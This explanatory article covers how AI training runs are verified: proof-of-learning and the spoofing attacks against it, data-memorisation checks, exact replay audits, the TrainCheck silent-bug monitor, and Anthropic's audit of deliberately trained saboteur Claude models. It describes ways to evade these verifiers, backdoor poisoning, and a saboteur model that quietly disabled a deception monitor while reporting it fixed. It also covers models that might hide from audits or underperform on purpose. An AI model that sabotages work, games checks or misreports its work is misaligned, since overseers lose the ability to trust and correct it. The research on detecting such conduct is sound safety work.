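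Repeating a training run may not reproduce the original model exactly, even when nobody has cheated. Jia and colleagues trained a small image model, then repeated the whole run with the same starting weights, batches and settings. The second model was about 96% as far from the first as an independently trained model would be. When they repeated only single steps, the difference was about 0.1% of that distance. The verifier therefore has to repeat short stretches and accept small discrepancies. *SciCheck* (2026) also re-runs short stretches, and judges the run as a whole by whether it looks like a genuine one.

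The discrepancies come largely from rounding, because different types of chip add numbers in different orders. Chips can also calculate *a* × *b* + *c* either by rounding after each operation or by rounding only at the end. With two significant digits, the first method turns 1.2 × 1.2 + 0.03 into 1.4 + 0.03, which rounds to 1.4, while the second gives 1.47, which rounds to 1.5. Each training step starts from the weights of the previous one, so small differences build up. *Hawkeye* (2026) therefore considers a simple comparison of outputs insufficient, since even a correct computation may not match exactly.

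Accepting discrepancies gives a dishonest trainer room to cheat. In *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022) created false records that passed verification and took less computation to produce than earlier fakes. They exploited the tolerance for rounding errors, which verifiers cannot set precisely because nobody has an exact model of how those errors affect training. They also exploited the fact that the verifier checked only the largest changes to the weights to save time, so a trainer who knew this could control which parts of the run were checked. They concluded that nobody can prove such a scheme secure without a better understanding of how training works.

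Jia and colleagues also designed the scheme for a different opponent. They wanted to settle who had trained a model, so they count a fake as a success only if it takes less computation than honest training. A saboteur at the bank may be willing to use as much computation as honest training takes.

### Checking which data the model learned from

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) allows for opponents who will spend more than that. Its goal, called proof-of-training-data, is for the trainer to convince a verifier that a particular data set produced the weights. The verifier receives the data, the code and the checkpoints.

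One of their tests relies on the fact that a language model predicts a text slightly better just after training on it. The verifier calculates

memorisation = average loss on unseen texts − loss on this text

If the average loss on unseen texts is 3.20 and the loss on one document is 3.05, the memorisation is the difference, 0.15. The average memorisation over many documents should jump at the first checkpoint after the model trained on them and then slowly fall. If it doesn't jump at the checkpoint that the records imply, the records are probably false.

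The trainer must also calculate the seed from the hashes of all the training examples, so changing one character in one example would completely change their order. This prevents the data-ordering attacks that Shumailov and colleagues described. An insider could still try 1,000 seeds, because the trainer may add any number they choose to the calculation.

Choi and colleagues tested their methods mainly on GPT-2, a language model with 124 million weights, by creating several kinds of false records.

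| What the trainer did | What reveals it |
|---|---|
| Joined the records of two separate runs | A jump in the weights, and no memory of the data before the join |
| Invented checkpoints between two real ones | No memorisation of the data listed for them |
| Left out some of the listed data | Too little memorisation of that data |
| Added a lot of unlisted data to one stretch | An unusually large change in the weights, which re-running confirms |
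| Added a little unlisted data to a few stretches | Nothing |

The new tests add about 1.3% to the computation of the original training when they use 1% of the data, not counting any parts of the training that the verifier re-runs.

The last row shows a serious weakness, because 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor in a model with 13 billion weights. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot yet detect inserted backdoors. The method also does not apply to reinforcement learning, where the data do not exist before training starts.

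### Exact replay

If all machines rounded the same way, the verifier would not need to accept any discrepancy. In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues at Gensyn (2026) achieved this for a language model with 1.6 billion weights. Gensyn's RepOps library fixes the order of every sum, always rounds *a* × *b* + *c* the same way, and calculates each random number from the seed and its position in the sequence. A training step then gives bit-for-bit identical results on NVIDIA chips, ordinary processors and Apple computers.

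Gensyn published the data, the code, a checkpoint for every 100 steps and a hash for every step. Anyone can repeat a step on a single machine and compare the hashes. If someone had added undisclosed data to that step, the hashes would differ. This test would not detect poisoned documents in the published data, but an auditor could search that data for them.

Training this way was about five times slower than with well-optimised PyTorch on the same six servers. The run is also not fully verified until people have repeated its roughly 85,000 steps. That is too many for one auditor with ordinary hardware, so Gensyn wants many people to check a few steps each. Because auditors repeat the steps with RepOps, a fault in that library could produce the same wrong result in both the original run and the audit.

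A client who pays another company to fine-tune a model might check only a random sample of training steps. *ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes a system in which the company first commits to its records by publishing hashes of them. The client then chooses which steps to check, so the company cannot alter its records of those steps afterwards. The client loads the nearest earlier checkpoint, repeats the training up to the chosen step, and requires the result to match the company's record exactly. This works only if the client uses the same type of chip and the same software as the company.

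If the company altered *k* of *N* steps and the client picks *s* of them, the chance of picking at least one altered step is

1 − (number of ways to pick *s* steps from the *N* − *k* honest ones) ÷ (number of ways to pick *s* steps from all *N*)

If the client picks 10 of 200 steps at random, the chance of picking at least one altered step is 5% when one step was altered, 23% when five were and 41% when ten were. The client also repeats the steps between the checkpoint and each pick, which in one calculation raised the chance of covering at least one of five altered steps to 55%. For a 95% chance of picking a single altered step, the client would need 190 picks. An attacker who edits the weights by hand, as Hong and colleagues did, needs to alter only one step.

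Xia and colleagues tried to improve these odds by focusing checks on steps with unusual reported losses or weight changes. In their 200-step runs with five altered steps, the most unusual 15% of steps included three of the five when the company had quadrupled the learning rate, but at most one when it had skipped updates. In a separate timing test, choosing steps this way cut audit time by 49% or 67% for changed learning rates but increased it by 38% for skipped updates. The researchers calculated the number of checks from knowing which steps were altered, information a real client would not have. A dishonest company could also report smooth numbers to keep its altered steps out of the suspicious group.

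The full system caught a false report in a test on a 7-billion-weight model. The company's record listed the size of one weight change as zero, but the replay gave about 0.085. Making training exactly repeatable and recording it slowed training by 13–50% for models of this size, depending on the length of the training texts. The audit also requires the company to show the client its data and checkpoints. Cryptographic proofs of fine-tuning, such as those published in 2025 and 2026, could avoid this disclosure, but they take extra computation to generate.

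Replay can also expose faulty hardware. *SDCs in the Wild* (2026) describes a ByteDance system for finding graphics chips that sometimes calculate wrong results without reporting an error. Such chips often pass general stress tests and fail only on particular training data, so the system, which has dealt with 40 incidents, repeats the exact job that went wrong. But every kind of replay also repeats any mistake in the approved code. If the engineer multiplied the loss on the wrong payments by ten, the weights from the replay would still match the original weights exactly.

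### Rules that a training run should obey

Software that monitors training while it runs can reveal some faults. *Training with Confidence* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) examines 88 silent errors, which harm a model without stopping the program. User code caused 32% of them and the training framework another 32%. The rest came from mathematical operations (12%), hardware (12%), compilers (8%) and other causes. Most of the cases came from bug reports for popular libraries, so the shares may differ elsewhere. Still, a reviewer who reads only the company's own code would miss many of these errors.

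One of the errors affected BLOOM, a language model with 176 billion weights that Hugging Face trained in 2022 on 384 graphics chips. The model was too large for one chip, so the software split most layers across several and gave each chip a full copy of the small remaining ones. The copies should have stayed identical, but because of a library bug, the program clipped the gradients for these layers on only the first chip, and the copies slowly diverged. The loss looked normal, and nobody noticed the problem for ten days.

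The rule that copies must stay identical would have revealed the bug at once. Jiang and colleagues built TrainCheck, a tool that learns such rules from training programs that work properly:

1. It runs a few good examples, such as those in PyTorch's tutorials, and records the function calls and the values of the weights.
2. It looks for patterns of certain types. Two values may always be equal, for instance, or one function may always run before another.
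3. It works out when each pattern holds. In the BLOOM case, weights on different chips are equal only if the software has marked their layer as not split.
4. It discards any pattern for which it can't find such a condition, since the pattern may be a coincidence.
5. It monitors a new training job and reports any broken rule, together with the records that show where the problem occurred.

TrainCheck can learn its rules from small example runs. It learned the rule for BLOOM from a run on two chips, and no rule in the tests needed more than four chips or 100 training steps. Small runs help because recording everything produces about 50 megabytes of data per step, even for a model with 70 million weights. When monitoring a real job, the tool records only what its rules need.

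Jiang and colleagues reproduced 20 real silent errors, and TrainCheck detected 18 of them within one training step. Existing methods caught two, according to the University of Michigan's *Improving AI models* (2025). The tool also found six previously unknown bugs in popular libraries. Developers confirmed all six and had fixed three by publication. *Plumbline* (2026) cites a similar tool, nnTrace, which looks for silent bugs in training spread over many machines.

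All 20 errors were accidents. TrainCheck is designed to detect incorrect operation, not poor choices of settings or loss functions, so it would probably miss the engineer's swapped labels. A saboteur could also obey the rules, because poisoned data pass through the same functions in the same order as clean data, and the copies of each layer stay identical while the model learns the backdoor.

### Examining the finished model

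Testers can look for bad behaviour in the finished model whatever its cause. Anthropic tested its own procedure for this in January 2026. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) prepared five versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Two were harmless, and the other three had learned to sabotage work done for Anthropic, for example by deleting data or breaking code.

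To train the saboteurs, the researchers told a model to sabotage Anthropic and recorded its responses to real tasks from inside the company. They then removed the instruction and the model's private planning from these records and trained new versions of the model on the rest. One version learned from blatant sabotage and two from subtler sabotage.

An automated agent held about 2,100 conversations, starting from about 700 different instructions. Bowman, who has a similar role in Anthropic's real audits, then had two hours to read the results and decide which versions were saboteurs. He classified all five versions correctly, putting the chance of sabotage above 97% for each of the three saboteurs and below 50% for each of the two harmless versions.

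In one conversation, a user asked a saboteur model to fix a memory problem that kept crashing a program that monitors AI systems for deception. The model changed the functions that load the warning signs so that they returned empty lists, then reported that it had fixed the program. The change would have stopped the crashes, but the program would no longer have detected anything.

The automated agent alone identified only the blatant saboteur. It usually recognised sabotage in individual conversations, but the evidence did not show up in its overall summary or average scores. If 2,080 conversations score 3 for bad behaviour and 20 score 10, the average is only 3.07. Bowman found the other two saboteurs by reading the conversations with the highest scores.

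This audit was harder than a normal one because the harmless versions misbehaved more often than Anthropic's released Claude models. Treutlein and colleagues think the automated agent would have succeeded alone if the comparison had been with the released Sonnet 4.5.

In other ways the task was easy. The researchers had not trained the saboteurs to hide from an audit, and some saboteurs stated their goal when the auditing agent could read their reasoning. The saboteurs also sabotaged some programming work unrelated to Anthropic, which gave the agent more chances to catch them. A model that recognised the audit could behave well until deployment. Another might deliberately underperform slightly, so that each failure looked like an honest mistake. Auditors would then have to compare its average performance over many tasks, which Anthropic's automated agents have not yet done effectively.

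A backdoor with a rare trigger is also harder to catch by sampling conversations. If a model misbehaved in one conversation out of 10,000, a sample of 2,100 would have only a 19% chance of including one in which it misbehaved.
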